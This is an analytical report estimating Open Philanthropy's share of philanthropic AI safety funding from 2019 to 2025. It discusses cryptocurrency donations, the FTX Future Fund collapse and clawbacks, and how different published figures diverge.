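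(28 × 9.34 + 3 × 1.2 + 2 × 6.6 + 44.4 − 63 − 2 × 15) ÷ 3 ≈ 77

The inputs for 2016 and 2017 ($6.6 million and $44.4 million) follow the award dates in the database. The 2018 total, which is poorly recorded, does not affect the result. The result is about $77 million in 2020 prices, or around $80 million in 2021 prices. It depends somewhat on the accuracy of Dillon's totals. If the true figure for 2020 were $5 million higher, the result would fall by a little over $3 million.

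The downloadable version of the database is misleading, so this report does not take its totals from it. Some grants carry both "Longtermism" and AI risk labels on the website, but the download keeps only one, according to a comment by the compiler of *Historical EA funding data*. Only three grants in the file had the AI label in 2022.

CSET received $46.9 million of the $80 million, leaving about $33 million for everything else. Even without CSET, Open Philanthropy's AI giving was roughly four times as large in 2021 as in 2019.

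### The cryptocurrency gifts

Other donors' giving grew too, mostly because of people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it $4 million, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI paid $1.25 million a year, so the two gifts together equalled almost 16 years of support at that rate. Both gifts came from outside the usual group of institutional funders, so a forecast based on those funders' budgets would not have included them.

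SFF gave between $10 million and its full $20 million to AI safety in 2021. The lower figure is based on about half its money going to AI, roughly the proportion before 2023. Adding the MIRI gifts and the 2019 range of $5 million to $15 million for everyone else, including the LTFF, gives a total of $35 million to $55 million. This may count a little of SFF's money twice, because the 2019 range already included its first grants.

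Buterin's other gift that year was far larger. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders* values the cryptocurrency he gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at $665.8 million, which is more than Open Philanthropy gave to all causes in 2019 and 2020 combined. The year before Buterin's gift, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $176,000.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves the $665 million out of its chart of yearly funding but includes a $25 million cryptocurrency donation to FLI. The $25 million is probably the part of Buterin's gift that FLI set aside for grants, and this report uses it as a generous guess at what FLI committed in 2021.

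| Treatment of Buterin's gift to FLI | Other giving in 2021 ($m) | Share with CSET | Share without CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 35–55 | 59–70% | 38–49% |
| Counted when spent ($25m in 2021) | 60–80 | 50–57% | 29–35% |
| Counted when received | 701–721 | 10% | 4% |

Counting the whole gift in 2021 makes some sense because Buterin decided to give it that year. Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI counts in full in 2021 for the same reason, and the MIRI gifts also count in full.

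But FLI makes grants of its own, and a gift this large works more like an endowment. Money that Moskovitz and Tuna put into Good Ventures counts as AI safety funding only once Open Philanthropy recommends an AI safety grant. Counting the whole gift to FLI in the year it arrived would compare one funder's yearly giving with another's savings. FLI could also spend the money slowly and on dangers other than AI. A commenter on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* expected it to spend well under $30 million in 2024. Even at $30 million a year, $665 million would last 22 years.

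Counting the gift when spent is therefore better, although the amount for 2021 is uncertain. If FLI committed between nothing and $25 million, Open Philanthropy's share that year was 50% to 70%, or 29% to 49% without CSET. The 10% figure is still useful as a measure of potential funding, because from 2021 onwards an organisation that Open Philanthropy turned down could apply to another funder with several hundred million dollars in reserve, if that funder was willing to spend it.

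From 2019 to 2021, Open Philanthropy committed about $158 million to AI safety, almost two thirds of it to CSET. Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropic giving to AI safety was 59% to 77%, or 34% to 55% excluding CSET. The lower range is close to its 37% to 49% share for 2015 to 2018 excluding OpenAI. In both periods, funding for one recipient accounts for much of Open Philanthropy's apparent dominance.

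| Year | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Other philanthropy ($m) | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, with CSET | 63 | 7–17 | 79–90% | Dillon; 80,000 Hours; Hewlett Foundation |
| 2019, without CSET | 8 | 5–15 | 35–62% | Dillon; 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | 15 | 5–15 | 50–75% | Dillon; 2019 range carried forward |
| 2021, with CSET | 80 | 35–80 | 50–70% | *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*; *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*; Longterm Wiki |
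| 2021, without CSET | 33 | 35–80 | 29–49% | As above, with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy for CSET |
| 2021, with CSET and all of Buterin's gift to FLI | 80 | 701–721 | 10% | As above, with EA Crux Project for the gift |

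## 2022 and 2023: the FTX Future Fund comes and goes

In late February 2022 AI safety gained a second large funder, the Future Fund, which was part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange. The fund aimed to spend at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion in principle, on projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). According to an effective altruism newsletter, *EA updates for April 2022* (2022), this would put the fund at a similar level to Open Philanthropy.

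FTX Future Fund (2022) reported making 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, by June 2022. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million, or 15% of the money. If the fund had spent $1 billion in the same proportions, about $150 million would have gone to AI, twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2022.

New people also decided where much of this money went. The fund had given more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. They chose the recipients, and the fund's staff screened each choice for possible harm, usually within 72 hours. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down might now get funding from one of them. Regrantors made 60 of the AI grants, worth $11 million, and an open call for applications led to another 15, worth $5 million. The staff found the one remaining AI grant themselves, and it was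 worth roughly $4 million.

The $20 million depends on how the fund sorted its grants. It presumably includes $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The fund supported Ought because its methods might help people supervise AI systems, but someone who sees Elicit as an ordinary software product would leave that grant out. The fund also filed $34 million under "Effective Altruism", and some of that may have helped people start careers in AI safety.

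### Bankruptcy and clawbacks

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

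Grantees still waiting for money had little prospect of getting it. Those with a binding agreement could file a claim as unsecured creditors, meaning that FTX had pledged no asset to back what it owed them. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that there might be nothing left for such creditors.

Grantees who had already received their money faced the risk of clawbacks. The bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, can demand the return of some past payments. It usually does this through a preference claim, which covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from about 11 August 2022. A fraudulent conveyance claim can go back two years but is harder to prove, because the estate has to argue that the company deliberately moved assets out of creditors' reach.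 The counsel expected the estate to ask for at least part of the money paid after 11 August, but a commenter on the post had spoken to lawyers who thought preference claims were very unlikely to apply to the fund's grantees.

By May 2024, the FTX estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to the *FTX Examiner Report*. That figure covers FTX's donations to all causes. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations, started with the largest, and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing.

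The estate also looked at payments from before August. In October 2023 it asked a court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, about $6.5 million that FTX had given it between May and September 2022 (crypto.news, *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*). Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the LTFF, paid the estate the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them by then and they had not agreed to extend the deadline.

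### How McAleese counted

Later writers often take their figures for 2022 and 2023 from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese. His original post, from July 2023, has the 2022 figures, and his updated version has those for 2023. He worked as follows:

1. He counted only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, leaving out near-term AI ethics.
2. He took the grant databases of the main funders: Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and the Future Fund. The Future Fund's website had gone offline, but a copy of its database survived.
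3. He added up each funder's AI safety grants by year. The LTFF also pays for work on other risks, so he estimated how much of its money went to AI: about $5 million of $10 million in 2022, and $4.3 million of $6.67 million in 2023.
4. He subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid double counting.
5. He counted the Future Fund's grants only up to 1 August 2022.

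The third step is the hardest to check. McAleese linked to his code, but he didn't state a rule in his post for deciding whether a grant counts as AI safety.

The fourth step may have changed nothing, because Good Ventures files its 2023 gifts to EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, under growing the effective altruism community. If McAleese selected Open Philanthropy's grants by their AI label, those gifts were never in his total. Selecting by label would also leave out any AI safety courses and fellowships that Open Philanthropy paid for from its community-building budget, making his figures for Open Philanthropy too low.

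Some double counting probably remains, because SFF also gave to the LTFF and McAleese describes no adjustment for that. The amount is small, since institutions other than Open Philanthropy supplied only about a tenth of the LTFF's income in 2022, which would be around $500,000 of its AI grants.

McAleese left smaller funds and individual donors out of his main count. He also left out company and academic spending, which he estimated separately. He estimated that members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, gave about $1 million a year to AI safety, and that other individuals gave $1 million or more. He excluded Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, because it was smaller and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy.

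McAleese's all-time total for Open Philanthropy allows a rough check on the earlier years. His updated post gives $336 million for AI safety, apparently to the end of 2023. Subtracting $73 million for 2022 and $46 million for 2023 leaves $217 million. The yearly figures for 2015 to 2021 add up to about $212 million, or $200 million if counted from 2017, when his wording suggests his total starts. These sums are close to his, which is reassuring about the indirect estimate for 2021 in particular.

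### Open Philanthropy's share in 2022

McAleese's figures for 2022 are $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from SFF and $5 million from the LTFF. Open Philanthropy's share that year depends on the Future Fund's contribution.

| Future Fund grants counted | Future Fund ($m) | All philanthropy ($m) | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants up to 1 August | 32 | 117 | 62% |
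| Grants up to June only | 20 | 105 | 70% |
| None | 0 | 85 | 86% |

McAleese chose his cut-off because, he wrote, many donations made after 11 August had to be returned. But a preference claim depends on when FTX paid the money, while his cut-off is based on when the fund made the grant. If the fund approved a grant in July and paid it in September, his total includes it even though the estate could have demanded the money back. If the fund had not paid by November, his total still includes the grant, but the grantee probably got nothing. McAleese warned that his figure could be too high for this reason. His total also leaves out a small September grant that the estate never pursued, even though the grantee kept the money.

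The $32 million figure may understate even what the fund promised. The Center for AI Safety received payments into September, so the total may leave out some of its $6.5 million. If it leaves out all of it, Open Philanthropy's share drops to 59%.

The middle row is probably closest to what grantees received. Grants made by June had more than four months to arrive before the collapse, and many were too small to be worth clawing back. Apart from Ought's $5 million, the regrantors' AI grants averaged about $100,000. The first row counts commitments when the funder makes them, as is usual, and it better describes the summer of 2022, when organisations were planning on the money arriving.

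Counting every promise can also count the same project's funding twice. After the collapse, Stern's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited the fund's grantees to apply to Open Philanthropy. Where Open Philanthropy replaced an unpaid Future Fund grant, the first row includes both grants.

The Future Fund committed $32 million in about five months, a rate of $77 million a year, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's $73 million. If it had kept up that rate for a full year and everyone else's giving had stayed the same, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 45%.

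### A smaller total in 2023

McAleese's figures for 2023 are $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF. Open Philanthropy's share is 46 ÷ 80.3, or 57%.

Open Philanthropy's share did not reach 86% after the loss of its largest rival, mainly because SFF's AI safety giving more than quadrupled. SFF's first round of 2023 alone gave about $13 million to AI safety. The updated *Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also counts Lightspeed Grants under SFF. This new programme, funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, planned to give away $5 million in its first round. If SFF had stayed at $7 million, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 80%, even with the fall in its own giving. If Open Philanthropy had again given $73 million while SFF grew, its share would have been 68%.

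Tallinn therefore replaced much of the Future Fund's money, but the field still relied on two very rich sources, Tallinn and the couple Moskovitz and Tuna. The main funders' total giving also fell from 2022, by 31% if the 2022 total includes the Future Fund's $32 million and by 6% if it includes none of it.

The 57% share is sensitive to missing donors. Adding McAleese's $2 million or so for individuals lowers it only to 56%, but another $10 million from funders he left out would lower it by about six percentage points. The Future of Life Institute may be one of those funders, since it still had most of Buterin's gift to spend.

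Open Philanthropy's total could also be too low. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a post from October 2023, counted about $36 million of Open Philanthropy's public AI grants from January to July and projected nearly $60 million for the year. With $60 million, its share would be 64%. But projecting from seven months is risky because grants are unevenly spread over the year, and McAleese could look back on the whole year.

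### The part that passed through the LTFF

These shares count everything the LTFF gave as its own, including money that came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese estimates that about 40% of the LTFF's 2022 income came from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF's own report on its grants, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), puts it at about 45%. Either way, a little over $2 million of the LTFF's $5 million for AI safety was originally Open Philanthropy's. Counting that money as Open Philanthropy's raises its 2022 share by about two percentage points, to 64% if all the Future Fund's grants are included and 88% if none are.

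McAleese's $3.1 million figure for Open Philanthropy's support in 2023 was already in his July 2023 post, so it cannot include anything from the second half of the year. That summer Open Philanthropy stopped giving the LTFF fixed grants. EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would instead add $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. EA Funds reported on 21 December that donors had used up the LTFF's whole match. The $3.1 million and the $3.5 million match add up to $6.6 million.

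The grant records fit this reading but do not confirm it, because they combine the LTFF with its sister fund for effective altruism projects. Good Ventures lists $3.15 million for the two funds and their running costs in February 2023. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) entry lists another $3.37 million in May, and a third entry lists $5.03 million in December. Half the total of the first two grants is a little over $3 million, close to McAleese's figure. The December grant is about the right size to be the match for both funds.

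If Open Philanthropy supplied only $3.1 million and the LTFF spent it in the same way as its other money, about $2 million went to AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 share is 60%. The most it could have supplied is $6.6 million, almost as much as the LTFF gave to all causes that year. Crediting Open Philanthropy with all $4.3 million of the LTFF's AI safety grants raises its share to 63%. That is an upper limit, since the LTFF had other donors and probably spent some of the match in 2024.

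This mattered more to individual researchers than a few percentage points suggest. The LTFF's median grant was $23,000, while Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $265,000, so someone seeking a few months' salary was more likely to go to the LTFF. That person was often applying indirectly for Open Philanthropy's money. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, also worked at Open Philanthropy.

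EA Funds wanted more independence from Open Philanthropy. Bergal was to step down as chair of the LTFF, and EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair the fund while working at Open Philanthropy again. The matching scheme gave small donors more say over how much the LTFF received, but Open Philanthropy still provided two of every three dollars the scheme brought in.

### After the second donor

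It soon became harder for small grantees to get funding. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF had raised its standards at the end of 2022 because there was less money for work on the long-term future. By their ratings, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Meanwhile, applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the LTFF had under $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met the higher standard.

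By September, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's match, according to Linch (2023), one of its managers. He no longer thought the fund was very short of money for the next six months, although it could still have made good use of more.

*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* described a wider funding shortage. It cited John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who had heard from grantmakers that they used to lack good projects to fund and now lacked money. This evidence was mostly word of mouth, but applications to Lightspeed Grants also suggested a shortage. About 600 applicants requested a total of around $150 million, 30 times what the programme had planned to give. Many of those applications may have been weak, so the ratio does not measure how much good work went unfunded.

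The same post estimated that the Future Fund's collapse had reduced funding for effective altruist causes by several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people had expected in 2022. AI safety probably lost much less, since only 15% of the Future Fund's early grants went to AI. Its loss was still large for a field whose main funders gave about $80 million in 2023.

Open Philanthropy, looking back on 2023, agreed that the collapse had left a "sizable funding gap" in work on AI risk and pandemics. Limited money and staff restricted how much of the gap it could fill. Its available assets had fallen by half over the previous couple of years and then recovered half of the loss. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, wrote that all its AI teams were badly short of staff. Even organisations with a strong case for replacing a lost Future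 Fund grant could therefore wait a long time for an answer.

In 2022 and 2023, Open Philanthropy gave 60% of philanthropic funding for AI safety if the Future Fund's $32 million is counted, and 72% if none of it is. Counting the money Open Philanthropy gave through the LTFF as its own raises the range to 62–76%.

| Year | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Other philanthropy ($m) | Share | Share including its money given through the LTFF | Sources |
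|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Future Fund grants to 1 August | 73 | 44 | 62% | 64% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2022, Future Fund grants to June | 73 | 32 | 70% | 71% | As above, with FTX Future Fund |
| 2022, no Future Fund grants | 73 | 12 | 86% | 88% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2023 | 46 | 34 | 57% | 60–63% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*; EA Funds |

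## 2024 and 2025: giving doubles, and the published figures diverge

Published figures for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million. For 2022 and 2023, most of the uncertainty was about how much other donors, such as the FTX Future Fund, gave. From 2024, Open Philanthropy's own giving is at least as uncertain.

### Three figures for 2024

In October 2024, Thomas Barnes spent a few hours reviewing Open Philanthropy's grants database for his *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. He took the grants filed under AI risk, excluded those for policy, and sorted the rest by research topic, judging mostly by their names. He found $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year, and his projections imply about $34 million for the full year.

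About 68% of the $28 million was for evaluations and benchmarks, tests of what AI systems can do. Excluding these, Barnes expected only $10.8 million of technical funding in 2024, compared with $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. He worried that the tests would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them.

The fall was probably smaller than Barnes projected. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had committed roughly $50 million to technical research over the whole year, including about $25 million for benchmarks. That leaves around $25 million for other technical work, which is 60% less than Barnes's figure for 2022, compared with the 83% fall he projected. Open Philanthropy also said that the British and American governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to check whether AI could help people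 carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics.

Open Philanthropy still thought it had spent too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior people, and disappointing results from earlier technical grants had made it slow to notice that better AI models were making technical research more useful. Ajeya Cotra, who had run its technical grantmaking, decided during 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress. Peter Favaloro took over the grantmaking late that year, after a search for an outside expert failed.

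The next figure, $63.6 million, comes from a table that McAleese attached to his overview of AI safety funding in January 2025. He also used Open Philanthropy's database, but he had a full year of grants and counted AI safety in general.

It is unclear how much policy work McAleese included. His total for 2023 was $46 million, only $2.6 million more than Barnes's total for that year's technical grants, excluding evaluations. Either Open Philanthropy spent almost nothing on AI policy in 2023, or it published many grants after McAleese made his count, or he left out most policy grants. In the last two cases, his totals for 2022 and 2023, and the shares based on them, are too low.

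The largest figure comes from Coefficient Giving itself, which stated in September 2026 that it had committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building.

Part of the $104 million gap between McAleese's figure and this one comes from how Open Philanthropy categorizes its grants. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records $2.16 million over three years for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks rather than under AI, as it often does with field-building grants.

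Some of the remaining difference is due to timing. Coefficient Giving usually publishes grants a few months after making them, so many from late 2024 were probably still missing from the database in January 2025. The database also left out most grants that Open Philanthropy advised donors other than Good Ventures to make. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, although much of that was for global health.

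### Whether the $168 million includes governance

Read literally, Coefficient Giving's wording leaves out the think tanks and policy researchers who have received some of the largest AI grants since 2019.

The arithmetic, however, suggests that the total includes governance grants. The technical safety team's $46 million leaves $122 million for everything else. Little of that can have gone to security, because according to Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, nobody on the staff had clearly been in charge of AI information security in recent years. Without governance grants, field-building would have to account for most of the $122 million. Yet the separate fund for catastrophic-risk work, where much of the field-building now appears, lists only $85 million for 2025, a year in which total AI giving doubled. Governance grants would easily make up the difference, but this is not proof, because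 some field-building grants may be in the AI fund's list instead.

The organisation's descriptions of its work provide some supporting evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes policy and technical safeguards as parts of the same strategy. The announcement that includes the $168 million figure also cites the renewal for Epoch AI as an example of the organisation's AI grants. Luke Muehlhauser of the governance and policy team helped recommend that renewal.

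The $168 million therefore probably includes governance. If it does not, Open Philanthropy gave more than that, and each additional $50 million would raise its 2024 share by four to six percentage points.

### The share in 2024

McAleese's table adds up to $111.2 million. It includes $10 million from the National Science Foundation, $9.9 million in research grants from OpenAI and $3 million from a fund set up by AI companies. The remaining $88.3 million was philanthropic giving, and Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million was 72% of it.

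Changing only the $63.6 million figure to $168 million raises the share to 87%. But the table also understates giving by SFF, the second-largest funder. McAleese listed $13.2 million, while SFF's own chart, which Manifund cites, shows $41 million for the year.

SFF ran more than one round in 2024, and McAleese seems to have counted only the main one. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives $19.86 million for that round, the same total McAleese started from before removing grants unrelated to AI. Another round, described in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), provided $4.1 million for research on mechanisms in AI chips that would let countries check one another's compliance with AI agreements without revealing private information.

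The two rounds total about $24 million. The other $17 million may include grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee recommended outside the rounds. The fund lists those grants together with the rest.

McAleese had put SFF's AI safety giving at $30 million in 2023, close to the $33 million on SFF's chart for that year. His figures suggest that SFF's giving fell by more than half in 2024, while SFF's own figures show it growing by a quarter.

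McAleese judged that two thirds of the main round was for AI, and the same share of the full $41 million would be $27 million. That estimate may be too low. The two largest grants in the round went to the political arm of the Center for AI Safety ($1.6 million) and to the Center itself ($1.1 million), while grants plainly unrelated to AI were small, such as $119,000 to the Charter Cities Institute. In 2025 about 86% of SFF's money went to AI, and the same share in 2024 would be $35 million.

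| Figures used | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Other philanthropy ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's table | 63.6 | 24.7 | 72% |
| Only Open Philanthropy's figure corrected | 168 | 24.7 | 87% |
| Only SFF's figure replaced, all causes | 63.6 | 52.5 | 55% |
| Both replaced, SFF for all causes | 168 | 52.5 | 76% |
| Both replaced, SFF for AI only | 168 | 39–47 | 78–81% |
| As above, with Longview and AISTOF | 168 | up to 84 | 67% |

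The last row adds two funders that McAleese left out. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so it probably moved no more than about $30 million in 2024. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), founded in 2023, gave at most $7 million in 2024, which is Manifund's estimate of the fund's all-time giving minus its giving in 2025 and 2026.

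Both funders were active in 2024, so the share was probably closer to 67% than 81%. It could be even lower if other donors are missing from the count, falling by two to three percentage points for each additional $10 million they gave.

A share of 67% would still be ten points above the 57% for 2023, but the two figures are not comparable because the 2023 figure comes from labelled grants in a database and the 2024 figure from Coefficient Giving's own, wider total. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy's giving grew 38%, from $46 million to $63.6 million. An increase from $46 million to $168 million would be nearly fourfold, but much of it would come from the change in what was counted.

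### The field's funders in 2025

For 2025 there are again three figures for Open Philanthropy's giving, but they are closer together. Open Philanthropy says it gave $351 million. The public grants list of its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, has 189 grants worth $324.3 million. Adding the 43 grants in its fund for catastrophic risks in general raises the total to $409.3 million.

The highest figure is probably too high for AI safety alone. The grants on both lists add up to $409 million, but the organisation's own total for AI safety is $351 million. At least $58 million of the listed grants must therefore fall outside its definition, and more if its total includes unpublished grants. That money could have gone to work on other catastrophes, or to governance work if the $351 million excludes it after all.

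The lists also keep changing. The catastrophic-risk total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million over two weeks in September 2026, presumably because someone re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Manifund's bulletin gives estimates for most of the other funders.

| Funder | 2025 giving ($m) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | A staff member's post, which gives "over $60M" |
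| SFF | 35 | Its own chart, all causes |
| Macroscopic | 30 | Manifund's estimate |
| AISTOF | about 15 | Manifund's estimate, mostly without itemised grants |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | Its announcement of 27 research projects |
| Manifund | 6 | Its own records, 144 projects |
| LTFF | 1.2 | Its grants database, 20 grants |
| Total | 157 | |

Coefficient Giving's share is 67% using the AI fund's list, 69% using its own statement and 72% using both lists. An $85 million difference in its giving changes the share by only five percentage points, because every dollar added to its giving also adds to the field's total.

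The estimates for the other funders are uneven. Longview has also reported directing over $75 million in 2025, but that total includes causes such as nuclear weapons policy. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare, though not everyone would count AI welfare as safety.

SFF's figure is easier to check. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies the recipients from their websites and finds that about $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The AI total ranges from $28.2 million to $30.6 million, depending on how one treats organisations that do several kinds of work. Using $29.4 million instead of $35 million raises Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point.

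Schmidt Sciences, which mostly funds academics, announced its 27 projects in February 2025, averaging about $370,000 each. It later chose 21 more projects, these on AI systems that use more computing power while answering a question. Those awards seem to date from early 2026, and Schmidt Sciences has not published their total.

The table probably counts $1.75 million twice, in AISTOF's row and in Manifund's, because AISTOF gave that amount through Manifund's platform in 2025. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 outside donors on AI safety. If its total includes grants it recommended to them, the same grants may appear in another funder's total.

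Donors missing from the table affect the share more. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries, had given more than $30 million in its first 18 months, though it does not say how much of that was in 2025. Adding $37 million for the two lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 69% to 64%. Other donors would need to have given $194 million more than the table shows for the share to fall to half.

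Announcements are not a reliable measure of what such donors give. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, at one point said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the figure is no longer on the foundation's website.

Counting multi-year commitments in full in 2025 probably overstates Coefficient Giving's share somewhat. That year it gave BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, $25.6 million for three years of work, or about $8.5 million a year.

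People seeking small grants had fewer options than the totals suggest. The LTFF had typically made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total, but its database lists 20 for 2025. Manifund's 144 projects replaced some of the lost grants, but most of the field's new money came from funders that choose recipients through their own research or give much larger sums.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

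In July 2022, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* extended its straight-line trend for yearly AI giving and predicted $105 million for 2025. The community forecast on the website Metaculus was $70.4 million. The actual total was $351 million, more than three times the first prediction and about five times the second.

The forecasts covered only grants with the AI label, so the closest match is the AI fund's list. Its total of $324.3 million for 2025 is still three times the extrapolated amount, and almost twice the $170 million extrapolated for 2030.

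The line implies about $93 million for 2024, well above McAleese's $63.6 million for labelled grants, so it would not have looked too low a year earlier. Some of the sudden jump is real, since the technical team's giving more than tripled, but late publication of grants and the reorganisation of the lists into funds probably exaggerate it.

A straight line fitted to seven yearly totals was always a weak basis for a forecast. Grants to a single think tank dominated two of those totals, and the line explained only about 42% of the variation. The method also could not account for a decision to spend faster. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend faster, and the answer depended partly on whether it could find enough good projects. It had just invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical safety research.

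### The case for more funders

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy argued that the field needed more donors because it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and had blind spots. As an example, it gave its own slowness in funding technical research in 2024. It was glad that AISTOF had been making independent grants in that area before Open Philanthropy caught up.

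Open Philanthropy thought other donors were needed most in policy. A conservative group gains credibility from identifiably conservative donors, and a group working on European law gains it from European donors. No amount of money from Good Ventures can provide that credibility.

Open Philanthropy also pointed out that when grantees want only a minority of their funding from one source, that limit works like a matching offer. If a grantee will take no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. If the limit is one third, each outside dollar lets it accept another 50 cents. Open Philanthropy has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches.

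Coefficient Giving's 69% share in 2025 suggests that the field as a whole was far from that goal. If Coefficient Giving had supplied less than half of every recipient's philanthropic money, its share of the total would also have been less than half. For its share to reach 69%, at least 38% of all philanthropic money for AI safety must have gone to recipients that got more than half of theirs from Coefficient Giving. This calculation uses commitments made in one year, so a grantee that was promised several years' money by one donor can look more dependent on that donor than it is. Income from governments or customers would also make a grantee less dependent on one donor than its philanthropic money alone suggests.

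Open Philanthropy estimated that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. It published no calculation, and it had a reason to be optimistic because it was asking those donors to take its advice. Still, some advantage is likely, because when the main funder passes over a type of work for reasons other than quality, it leaves good projects of that type for others to fund.

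Open Philanthropy also argued that the field is small. Philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023. Open Philanthropy estimated that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, of which Open Philanthropy's $168 million would be only 22% to 37%.

Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the giving of known funders, which totaled between $207 million and $252 million including Open Philanthropy. By that total, climate giving was roughly 36 to 72 times as large as AI safety giving. Open Philanthropy may have used a broader definition of AI safety, known of private gifts that no list includes, or rounded very generously. Since it did not explain its estimate, the sum of individual funders' giving is a better basis for calculating its share. But if hundreds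 of millions of dollars in private gifts exist, Open Philanthropy was much less dominant in 2024 than it appears from the public figures.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The risk of relying on one donor had become concrete in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas within the causes it supported. Those areas made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one cause. By default, it would also no longer expand into new causes. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it stressed that this was no judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

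Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas affected, so much of the available information comes from organisations that lost money. In replies to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, the research group Rethink Priorities said it had lost funding for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. It estimated that it had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers, reported that Open Philanthropy no longer funded community-building aimed at high-school students. Another reply listed Lightcone Infrastructure as having lost funding. Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk.

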